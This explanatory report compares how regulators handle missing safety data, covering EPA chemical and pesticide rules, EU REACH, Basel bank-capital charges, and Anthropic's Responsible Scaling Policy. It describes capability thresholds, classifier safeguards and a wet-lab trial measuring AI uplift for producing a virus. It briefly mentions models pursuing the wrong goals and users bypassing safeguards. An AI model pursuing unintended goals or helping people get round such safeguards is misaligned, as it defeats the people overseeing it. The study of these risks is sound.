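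EPA also obtained data without issuing rules. It negotiated test agreements for about 60 chemicals, and in 1998 it began a voluntary programme covering about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in large volumes. Public data on such chemicals were sparse. When EPA searched for test results on 2,863 of them, it found all six basic types for only 7% and none for 43%. By 2005, companies had not agreed to supply the basic data for about 300 of the chemicals in the programme.

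The 1976 Act did not require tests for new chemicals either, but companies had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production and hand over any data they had. If EPA raised no objection in that time, the company could go ahead. EPA mostly predicted a new chemical's toxicity from its resemblance to tested chemicals. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on about 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, including more than 1,600 that companies withdrew.

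### New chemicals since 2016

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. Before then, EPA could restrict a new chemical for lack of data only if it also found a possible risk or substantial production and exposure, and even then the restriction was optional. The Act now requires EPA to issue an order whenever the available information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects, without a second finding. The order must limit or prohibit the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, without regard to cost. The company may start production while it develops any information EPA requires, but only if it obeys the order.

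Congress also changed what happens when EPA misses its deadline. Under the old law, a company could put a chemical on the market if EPA had not acted in time. The company must now wait for a formal decision, however long that takes, although EPA usually has to refund the company's fee if it is late.

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline in less than 10% of the new-chemical reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The law lets EPA extend a review to 180 days, but National Law Review, citing GAO, says that reviews took longer than that between 53% and 90% of the time. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 had experienced delays, ten said the process had hurt them financially, and six said it gave an advantage to existing chemicals that compete with the new ones. The sample was small, and GAO did not check the companies' accounts of their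 losses.

By June 2026 the backlog was 571 submissions, down from 584 in January, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). EPA had found only 13 new chemicals, microorganisms or uses that year "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. In every other review it completed, it found that the substance or use might present one, so it had to issue an order.

It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the rule on missing data. Richard Engler, a chemist speaking for an industry coalition at a Senate hearing in March 2026, blamed the vague phrase "may present" rather than a lack of data. He said EPA restricts even biodegradable substances on its own list of safer ingredients. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the same hearing that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's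 *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation* (2026). An understaffed agency would be slow under almost any standard, but its delays keep chemicals off the market only if the law makes companies wait for its decision.

The orders do not necessarily produce the missing data, either. A critic quoted in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* complains that EPA has the authority to require tests but rarely uses it. The statute sets no deadline for supplying the data. A company that can tolerate its order, for example because its workers already wear protective equipment, has little reason to pay for a study, and the provisional restriction may last indefinitely.

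Republicans in Congress proposed to weaken the new rule in 2026. Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) explains that a House draft would let EPA find that a new chemical may present an unreasonable risk only if the risk is "more likely than not" to occur. Manufacturers asked for this standard of proof in the EHA case and did not get it. EPA could seldom meet it for an untested chemical. As under the benzene decision, a 30% chance that a chemical causes cancer would not be enough. The draft would also make the orders optional.

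A separate Senate draft focused on making reviews faster and more predictable. Freedhoff supported parts of it but warned that other parts could prevent EPA from getting the data it needs. By June nobody had formally introduced either draft. No Democrat at the Senate hearing fully supported the Senate draft, and in November Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, as Aidala (2026) describes in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*. Neither draft is likely to become law without large changes.

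### A tenfold factor for children

When data on a pesticide are missing, the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 lowers the dose that counts as acceptable, rather than permitting or forbidding the pesticide on that basis. EPA must apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children to account for possible harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. It may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that margin would be safe for them.

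Suppose the highest dose without an observed effect in animals is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. EPA normally divides this by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, which gives 0.1 mg/kg. The children's factor reduces it to 0.01 mg/kg, so the acceptable amount for a 10-kilogram child falls from 1 milligram a day to 0.1. If food residues would expose that child to 0.3 milligrams a day, the pesticide would exceed the acceptable amount only if EPA applied the children's factor.

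The toxicologists who set drinking-water levels for MCHM also divided by ten for missing studies, but they were following professional custom. For pesticides, Congress set the number and the conditions for removing it. That gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for research, since a convincing study can raise the acceptable dose tenfold. The penalty for missing data is also milder than a ban, so a pesticide with very low residues can stay on sale.

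EPA has dropped the factor more often than it has kept it. GAO's 2000 audit, *Children and Pesticides*, reported that EPA had decided 49 of the first 105 pesticides needed some additional factor. In 2013, GAO counted 412 decisions since 1996. EPA had applied no extra factor in 61% of them, a threefold factor in 14%, the full tenfold factor in 22%, and a factor of 30 in 3%.

*Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) gives more recent figures. Naidenko, a scientist at the campaign organisation Environmental Working Group, reviewed EPA documents on 59 pesticides. Twelve were organophosphates, insecticides that can affect developing brains, and EPA had kept the tenfold factor for 11 of them. For the other pesticides, it applied an extra factor in only five of 41 assessments of long-term exposure through food.

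Naidenko considers this a missed opportunity to protect children. But the Act allows EPA to drop the factor when the data are good enough, so a low rate could also mean that manufacturers have supplied the studies. Some of Naidenko's figures support that reading. EPA used an extra factor for 11 of the 27 pesticides whose inhalation risks it assessed, usually because of a data problem such as a missing inhalation study.

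EPA decides what counts as a gap in the data, so it may treat a manufacturer's file as complete once every required study is submitted, even if an important question remains unanswered. According to Naidenko, EPA's inspector general wrote in 2006 that the required tests did not sufficiently examine behaviour, learning or memory in young animals.

Something similar happened with chlorpyrifos, the only organophosphate in Naidenko's review that lost its factor. In 2016 EPA applied the full factor of ten, in line with its policy for organophosphates, because it did not know what dose affects children's brain development. In 2017 it dropped the factor, citing a manufacturer's unpublished study that compared young and adult rats. EPA called the study well designed. The study measured the inhibition of an enzyme in the nervous system, so it could show that young rats were about as sensitive as adults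 to that effect, but the doubt about brain development remained.

A federal appeals court enforced the requirement to explain such decisions in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2011). It found that EPA had not identified reliable data to justify a smaller factor in some of its assessments of dichlorvos, another insecticide. GAO reports that EPA issued a new order the next year, admitting that its earlier shorthand "hid rather than elucidated its reasoning". EPA gave a longer explanation and kept the same threefold factor.

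### No data, no market

The European Union went furthest in making companies supply data. Its REACH regulation requires them to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, *REACH Compliance*, 2017). They may sell it only after registering it and providing the required safety information, according to BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. The rule covers chemicals already on the market as well as new ones.

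Companies responded by filing thousands of registrations. BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations* reports that the European Chemicals Agency had checked more than 1,000 of them by the end of 2013 and found that 69% broke at least one requirement. The agency had not chosen most of these files at random, so the rate across all registrations may have been lower.

German officials then checked a much larger group of 1,932 registrations from 2010 for seven types of information that regulators consider important (ECHA, the European agency, 2015). Only one file met the requirements for all seven, according to *REACH Compliance*, published by Germany's environment ministry (BMUV). The reviewers could not reach a firm conclusion on 42% of the files. Common faults included testing a different material from the one registered and not following the proper test guidelines.

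The German Environment Agency's later *REACH Compliance* (2020) counted individual entries, such as the data on one kind of toxicity, instead of whole files. On average, 45% of the entries it evaluated complied, 24% did not, and 31% were too complex to judge. This higher rate is compatible with the earlier finding of a single good file among 1,932. If each of seven entries had an independent 45% chance of complying, fewer than 1 file in 250 would comply on all seven (0.45⁷ ≈ 0.004). A file can therefore fail as a whole and still contain a good deal of useful information.

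Many of the undecided files relied on substitutes for test results. REACH lets a company use data from a similar chemical, or argue that a test is unnecessary, if it gives a justification. This can save money and animals' lives, and it is sometimes good science. But regulators have to read the justification closely to know whether it holds, whereas they can spot a missing study at a glance. To sell a chemical, a company needs a file that the authorities will accept, which is a lower standard than a file that would reveal a danger.

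The ban on selling chemicals without data is therefore only as effective as the authorities' checks of that data. Even so, the European authorities had files in which they could find mistakes, whereas EPA found no basic test data for 43% of the high-volume chemicals it examined in 1998.

### Why companies may prefer not to know

Legal scholars have argued that the law in this field gives companies a reason not to test their chemicals, and the 1976 Act is an example. A company that learned its chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell EPA immediately. If it tested the chemical and found nothing wrong, it generally did not have to report the result and gained no legal protection from the test. Testing could therefore only worsen a company's legal position, as with the firm in the earlier example that avoids even a free test.

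Mary Lyndon argued in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989) that markets will not correct the lack of toxicity data. Buyers cannot easily tell a well-tested chemical from an untested one, so they will not pay more for it. The company bears the cost of a study, while much of the benefit goes to workers, neighbours and rival firms that use the same chemical. Lyndon concluded that the law has to ensure that somebody produces the data.

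Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) extended the argument to lawsuits. An injured person usually has to prove that the product caused the illness, which is nearly impossible if nobody has studied the product's effects. A manufacturer that skips basic tests therefore deprives future plaintiffs of evidence, which weakens the incentive to be careful that the threat of damages should create. Wagner proposed that courts presume causation when a manufacturer had not done a minimum of testing, unless the manufacturer could prove otherwise.

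This account explains why so few companies tested their chemicals voluntarily, although it does not show that they expected bad results. Many may have seen no reason to spend the money. It also predicts that companies will produce more data when they lose something by not having it, and experience with pesticides and REACH broadly supports this prediction. But companies still choose which laboratory to hire and which arguments to make, so a law that rewards them for submitting data also rewards them for submitting data that look reassuring.

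The main reply is that tests are expensive and not always worth the cost to society. When EPA ordered tests of one industrial chemical, mesityl oxide, in the mid-1980s, it estimated their cost at $1.9 million to $2.8 million, according to Environmental Law Reporter. If tests cost $2 million and the expense is spread over ten years of sales, they add 1 cent per pound to the cost of a chemical that sells 20 million pounds a year, about as much as EHA. They add $10 per pound for a chemical that sells 20,000 pounds a year, which may make it unprofitable. EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that companies often dropped a new chemical with an uncertain market when the agency asked for test data.

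Some of those chemicals might have been safer than the ones already in use. Suppose an old solvent causes ten deaths a year, and a proposed replacement has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of being equally dangerous. Switching at once would prevent eight expected deaths a year, so waiting two years for data would result in 16 more expected deaths. If the new chemical would not replace anything, the same wait would instead prevent four expected deaths. A law whose requirements depend only on how much is known about the new chemical treats both cases alike.

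The reply is persuasive about rules that demand the same tests of every new product, but regulators can reduce the cost of testing without assuming that untested products are safe. Even before 2016, some of EPA's orders allowed production under workplace controls and required toxicity tests only once output reached a certain volume. The company paid for the study when it had sales to cover the cost and more people were likely to be exposed.

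Regulators can also require tests of the older competitor. The 2016 amendments made this easier by letting EPA order tests of existing chemicals without a full rulemaking. Yet National Law Review reports that EPA issued no such order between October 2024 and June 2026, and that it was unlikely to issue more until it reviewed studies that companies already hold. EPA has postponed the deadline for submitting those studies to May 2027.

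## Bank capital: charges for risks that cannot be modelled

Pesticide law cuts the acceptable dose tenfold when data are missing. Bank regulators can adjust for missing data more finely, because the duty they enforce is already an amount of money. A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. If it has $100 million of loans and securities and owes $92 million to depositors and other lenders, its capital is $8 million, and it can lose that much and still repay everyone. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets, and they let some banks calculate the requirement for trading losses with their own models. Because the duty grows with measured risk, regulators need a rule for risks that a bank cannot measure.

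The international rule comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards take effect only when countries adopt them.

### Counting prices

A trading model starts from risk factors, which are the market prices and rates that determine what a bank's positions are worth. A share price is one example, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro is another. To estimate how far a factor might move, a bank needs a record of how it has moved before. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version current in August 2026, lets a bank model a factor only if the bank can find enough real prices for it:

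- at least 24 in a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four; or
- at least 100 in the past 12 months, however unevenly they fall.

A bank can count at most one price a day. The price must come from an actual transaction or from a committed quote, at which the dealer has to trade if asked. The bank may count trades between other parties, including those it learns about from an audited data vendor, but not its own valuations.

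These cut-offs are blunt. A factor with 23 prices fails, and so does one with 24 prices that all fall in the first half of the year, but a bond that traded every day for five months and then stopped would pass. Supervisors can still exclude a factor that passes if they think the data unsuitable. They need that power because a bank may pass the test with one set of prices and build its model on another.

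The result also depends on how a bank groups its prices. Suppose it finds 20 prices a year for a company's two-year bonds and 20 for its three-year bonds, on different days spread through the year. If the bank counts them separately, both maturities fail. But the Basel Committee offers standard groups, one of which runs from 1.5 to 3.5 years. The bank has 40 prices in that group, so both maturities pass.

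### What a failed factor costs

For factors that pass, the Basel Committee bases the charge on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes during a period of market stress. The calculation assumes that the bank needs 10 to 120 days to sell or hedge the position, depending on the type of factor. If a factor fails, the bank must calculate a separate charge for it from a stress scenario that is at least as prudent as this calculation and assumes at least 20 days.

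A bank that cannot produce a scenario its supervisor accepts must assume the maximum possible loss. For a share it owns, that loss is the share's entire value.

Consider shares in two small companies, for which the standard period is 20 days whether or not the price passes the test. The bank's holding in each would lose $10 million under stress. One share has 24 well-spaced prices and the other has 23. The Committee multiplies the modelled total by at least 1.5, but it applies no multiplier to the stress charge. If the bank's portfolio stays the same for several months, it needs this much capital:

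| Millions of dollars | Share with 24 prices | Share with 23 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Share held alone | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Share plus an unrelated modelled share of equal risk | 21.2 | 25.0 |
| Share plus a modelled hedge that fully offsets it | 0 | 25.0 |

Held alone, the share with less data requires less capital, which is odd for a rule meant to be cautious. The penalty appears when the bank also holds other assets. Two unrelated shares seldom have their worst days together, so if both can be modelled, their joint loss is about $14.1 million (√(10² + 10²)) instead of $20 million, and the multiplier raises that to $21.2 million. If one of them is the share with 23 prices, the bank adds a $10 million stress charge to the $15 million it already needs for the other, for a total of $25 million. It gets no credit for diversification between the two, or even for a perfect hedge.

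Withholding that credit makes sense because a hedge works only if two prices move together, and a bank that rarely sees one of the prices has little evidence that they do. The bank can reduce the penalty by splitting the share's price into a part that follows a well-observed market index and a remainder specific to the company. It can then model the first part and calculate a stress charge only for the remainder, which it cannot measure.

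The rule could do harm in a crisis by raising capital requirements just as banks are losing money, because many risk factors could fail the modellability test at once when trading falls sharply. Supervisors may then treat those factors as modellable, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances, and the Committee says that this should not lower capital requirements.

### A formula for operational risk

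Banks also lose money through fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and mistakes. Regulators call the risk of such losses operational risk. The Basel Committee used to let banks model these losses too. A bank that did so had to estimate, often from a decade or two of records, the annual loss it would expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years. In 2017 the Committee withdrew this option because the models were too complex and their results could not be compared between banks.

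The replacement is a standard formula with three inputs:

1. **The size of the business.** The bank adds up its interest and dividend income, its fees and its trading results, averaged over three years. A trading loss counts as much as a trading profit, since the aim is to measure volume.
2. **A rate that rises with size.** The charge is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that.
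3. **Past losses.** The bank multiplies the result by a factor based on its average annual operational losses over ten years.

For a bank whose business measures €2 billion, the first two steps give 0.12 × €1 billion + 0.15 × €1 billion = €270 million. If L is the bank's average annual loss in millions of euros, the multiplier is ln(e − 1 + (15L/270)^0.8). It equals 1 when losses average €18 million a year. If they average €36 million, the multiplier is 1.24 and the charge rises to €335 million. With no losses, the charge falls to €146 million.

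But the Committee lets countries fix the multiplier at 1, and the EU and the UK have done so, so all three versions of this bank would hold €270 million there. The US proposal is similar. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it would base the requirement on business volume, with reductions for activities such as investment management that have produced smaller losses. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that regulators wanted to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of the current models.

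The formula thus uses size as a proxy for risk. Supervisors can check the calculation easily, and a bank cannot lower its charge by choosing convenient assumptions, but if the multiplier is fixed, preventing fraud does not lower the charge either. Including past losses gives the bank some reward for better controls, but the full reward takes years to arrive, and the charge may still reflect failures the bank has already corrected.

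The Basel Committee still lets banks model trading losses from company defaults, at the same once-in-1,000-years level. It concedes that nobody can robustly validate such a model by comparing its predictions with actual losses, so banks rely on stress tests and other indirect checks. The American proposal would require a standard formula for these losses too.

### Do the charges follow danger or data?

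Two banks can face different charges for the same share, even though it is equally risky for both, because one has bought better price data. Banks have long complained of a similar mismatch between charges and risks in the market-risk rules as a whole. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a derivatives trade body, said parts of an earlier US proposal would raise capital requirements "in a manner that is not aligned with the risks" and discourage banks from using their own models (ISDA (2024)).

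The latest dispute is about risk factors with good-quality data but too few prices. American regulators propose to include these factors in a bank's model and also add the stress charge. In the example above, the share with 23 prices and its perfect hedge would need $10 million instead of $25 million, because the hedge would offset the share in the model. But the share held alone would need $25 million instead of $10 million. Three financial trade associations argue in *ISDA SIFMA IIF Respond to 2026 US Basel III Proposal* (2026) that this gives too little credit for diversification, and they want to drop the stress charge for these factors.

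The regulators refer in their proposal to the "inherently higher model and liquidity risk" of factors with infrequent prices. This is a better answer for bank capital than it would be for chemicals. A bank will probably struggle to sell a seldom-traded share in a crisis, so the scarcity of prices is itself some evidence of danger, whereas a lack of tests on a solvent is little evidence of whether it is toxic.

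The two sides are also closer than the argument suggests, because both accept that missing prices justify some extra capital. The regulators asked for comments on dropping the stress charge and instead raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.70. The associations replied that 1.57 would be enough, because it has the same effect as moving these factors up one step in the scale of selling periods, for example from 20 days to 40.

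The industry's own figures suggest that this dispute is small. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) reports a study of the eight largest and most interconnected American banks. The study found that the proposal would raise their market-risk requirements by about 30% if they kept their current model approvals, and by about 89% if they used only the standard formulas. The equivalent range for the 2023 proposal was 73% to 101%, according to ISDA.

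Changing the treatment of factors with too few prices would reduce the eight banks' risk-weighted assets, the total to which regulators apply the capital percentage, by $6 billion, compared with $108 billion from changes to the charge for defaults. At a capital requirement of 10%, the $6 billion reduction would free $600 million, compared with the roughly $1,025 billion of highest-quality capital that the banks hold together.

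The $6 billion figure excludes factors with poor-quality data and is the net effect of replacing one charge with another. The associations do not publish the share of capital that comes from all factors that fail the price test. The study is also based on current model approvals, so it would not account for any bank that gives up its models because of the new rules.

In remarks published by Mondo Visione, ISDA warned that the proposed US rules were so complex that they threatened to "choke off the use of internal models altogether". Its 2026 figures suggest that the largest banks, at least, would keep their models. Moving from a 30% increase to an 89% increase would mean about 45% more market-risk capital (1.89/1.30 ≈ 1.45), which is a strong reason to keep a model even if it is expensive to run. A smaller bank with less trading might well decide that the saving does not cover the cost.

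The Federal Reserve already sets an additional capital buffer for each large bank from an annual stress test that includes operational losses. In the Financial Services Forum's *Joint Trades Comment on Regulatory Capital and Standardized Approach for Risk-Weighted Assets* (2026), banking groups also object that the new operational-risk charge overlaps with this buffer. Overlap is a real drawback of adding a general charge to an existing system, but regulators could correct it without bringing back the models.

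### Adoption in 2026

The United States has not yet adopted the standard. Regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal and in March 2026 issued a new one, which would let banks use their own models only for market risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

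The EU has applied the operational-risk formula since January 2025. That year it postponed the market-risk rules until January 2027, so that European banks would not face them long before their American competitors. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) planned to begin most of the package in January 2027 and the new rules on trading models a year later. The PRA described the nine responses to its proposals on those models as generally supportive. Some welcomed its more flexible treatment of risk factors with too few prices when banks test their models against actual results.

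The EU and the UK also bar a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the US proposal does not apply this floor to market-risk models. A floor protects against a bad model even if supervisors never identify it, but it also raises the charge for some banks whose models are right.

### Why other safeguards are less flexible

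Capital absorbs losses from any cause, up to its amount. The $10 million that a bank holds against a rarely traded share can also cover losses from a fraud or a bad loan. Regulators can therefore misjudge individual risks and still require about the right total. Most other safeguards address only a particular harm. A respirator protects against bad air but not against fire, and the safeguards that AI companies attach to capability thresholds mostly target specific kinds of misuse. If nobody knows what harm a product might do, choosing a safeguard is hard, however much its maker is willing to spend.

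Extra capital also costs a bank less than its size suggests, because the bank doesn't spend it. If raising money from shareholders costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing it, an extra $10 million of capital costs the bank $500,000 a year. A factory that installs $10 million of filters spends the whole sum and cannot recover much of it if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Regulators can therefore justify a cautious capital charge at a lower probability of harm than they would need to justify requiring the filters.

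Capital works well for financial losses because it can cover them after they happen, but it cannot restore the health of a worker with leukaemia. The Committee's last resort, the maximum possible loss, is also hard to use outside finance. A bank knows the most it can lose on a share it owns, but nobody can state the greatest harm an untested chemical might do.

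## Anthropic and OpenAI: capability tests without a clear answer

AI companies have no all-purpose safeguard like bank capital, and they often have to choose protections before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy for making that choice, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is voluntary and Anthropic can revise it, but for a time it contained a clearer rule for missing data than most statutes do. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

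### If-then commitments

The policy consisted of conditional promises. If a model reached a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft by criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had four main thresholds, two of them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

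| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected, but not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has mitigated the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals |
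| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Anthropic also appeared to promise to stop if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. The 2023 version of its policy said that following the scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reproduces this passage and a comment by an Anthropic employee, who had quoted it in reply to a critic's complaint that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause.

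By 2025 the policy described the steps in more detail. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

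The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

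### The precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had the burden of proof. To keep a model at ASL-2, it had to do four things:

1. identify the most likely and most harmful ways in which people could misuse the model;
2. produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
3. show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training;
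4. forecast whether further training or better techniques would change the results before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It also had to check that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a substantial period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out.

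OSHA had tried to treat carcinogens in a similar way before the benzene decision, and one objection was that no company could prove a safe level existed. Anthropic's test was easier to pass at first, because a weak model plainly cannot guide someone through making a weapon, but it became harder as the models improved.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without finding that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic has described this as "a precautionary decision", taken because better test results meant that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

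The lack of a clear measurement therefore increased Anthropic's duty, as its policy had said it would. But the company also narrowed that duty the same month. The only change in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, was to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security had to prevent. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many people bypassing the safeguards than from someone stealing the model. That is plausible, but the change shows that a company writing its own rules can weaken a safeguard even when it follows its rule for when the safeguard applies.

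### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later, Anthropic still did not know whether its models had crossed the threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work.

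Earlier human trials had a similar limitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet access, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The quality of a plan is only a proxy for danger, because someone who writes a good plan may be unable to carry it out.

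Anthropic says it then supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people handle real cells and chemicals. It does not name the trial, but the description and timing fit one by the nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience took part, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

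The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model the essential steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in research.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
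| Rate the researchers assumed for all three tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The trial showed no apparent benefit from the models, but too few people finished to estimate the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could have been anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

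Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached the step. The researchers also built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, including two simpler ones outside the core sequence. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They built the model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

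The trial may also understate how much the models could help someone more skilled at using them. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. A separate computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI gave novices substantial help across eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Together, the studies suggest that the models helped novices much more with intellectual work than with manual work, but they don't show how far that help would get an attacker.

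Even a precise result might not have settled whether the model met the CBRN-3 threshold, which refers to models that "significantly help" people. Anthropic never said whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count. A larger trial can narrow the range of estimates, but someone would still have to decide how much help is significant.

### Results that arrive too late

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the researchers published the results on 18 February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to one of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By publication, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the results described models that were several generations old.

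The author recommends running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quick tests are informative. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for a leading AI company, but it took four people more than a year. This schedule would work only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after a bad result. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. The author also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop.

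A company can decide whether safeguards are worthwhile without waiting for a conclusive trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The respondents' median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three tasks. They also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards, so most of them did not regard the trial as proof of safety.

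The survey also asked respondents what they would think if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an outbreak would cause $1 trillion in damage, the extra 0.4 percentage points add $4 billion a year in expected harm. If there is a 10% chance that current models already give that much help, the expected harm is $400 million a year, and safeguards that prevented half of it would be worth up to $200 million a year across the industry. These inputs are guesses, and the forecasts included accidental releases as well as attacks. But the calculation shows how ASL-3 could be sensible even though the best available trial found no significant effect.

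### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, six days after the trial's results appeared, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It has revised the new version several times since. This table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | It acts as though the model has crossed it | It discusses in a public report whether it believes the model has crossed it |
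| A model can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| A model can help experts develop new kinds of weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected | ASL-3-strength safeguards covering more uses, with stronger ones recommended for the whole industry |
| The required safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model and a pause in training | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

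Anthropic thus kept its existing protections but stopped promising the more demanding ones, such as security against theft by some of the most capable attackers. It now recommends these to the industry and says it will promote them, but that it "cannot commit to following" them on its own.

The recommendations used to list specific controls for each level. Now a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. When nobody can measure a model's abilities, the developer can assume the worst about them and show that the safeguards would still hold. But someone has to judge whether the argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about this, and says the best solution would be for third parties to decide, probably under national regulation.

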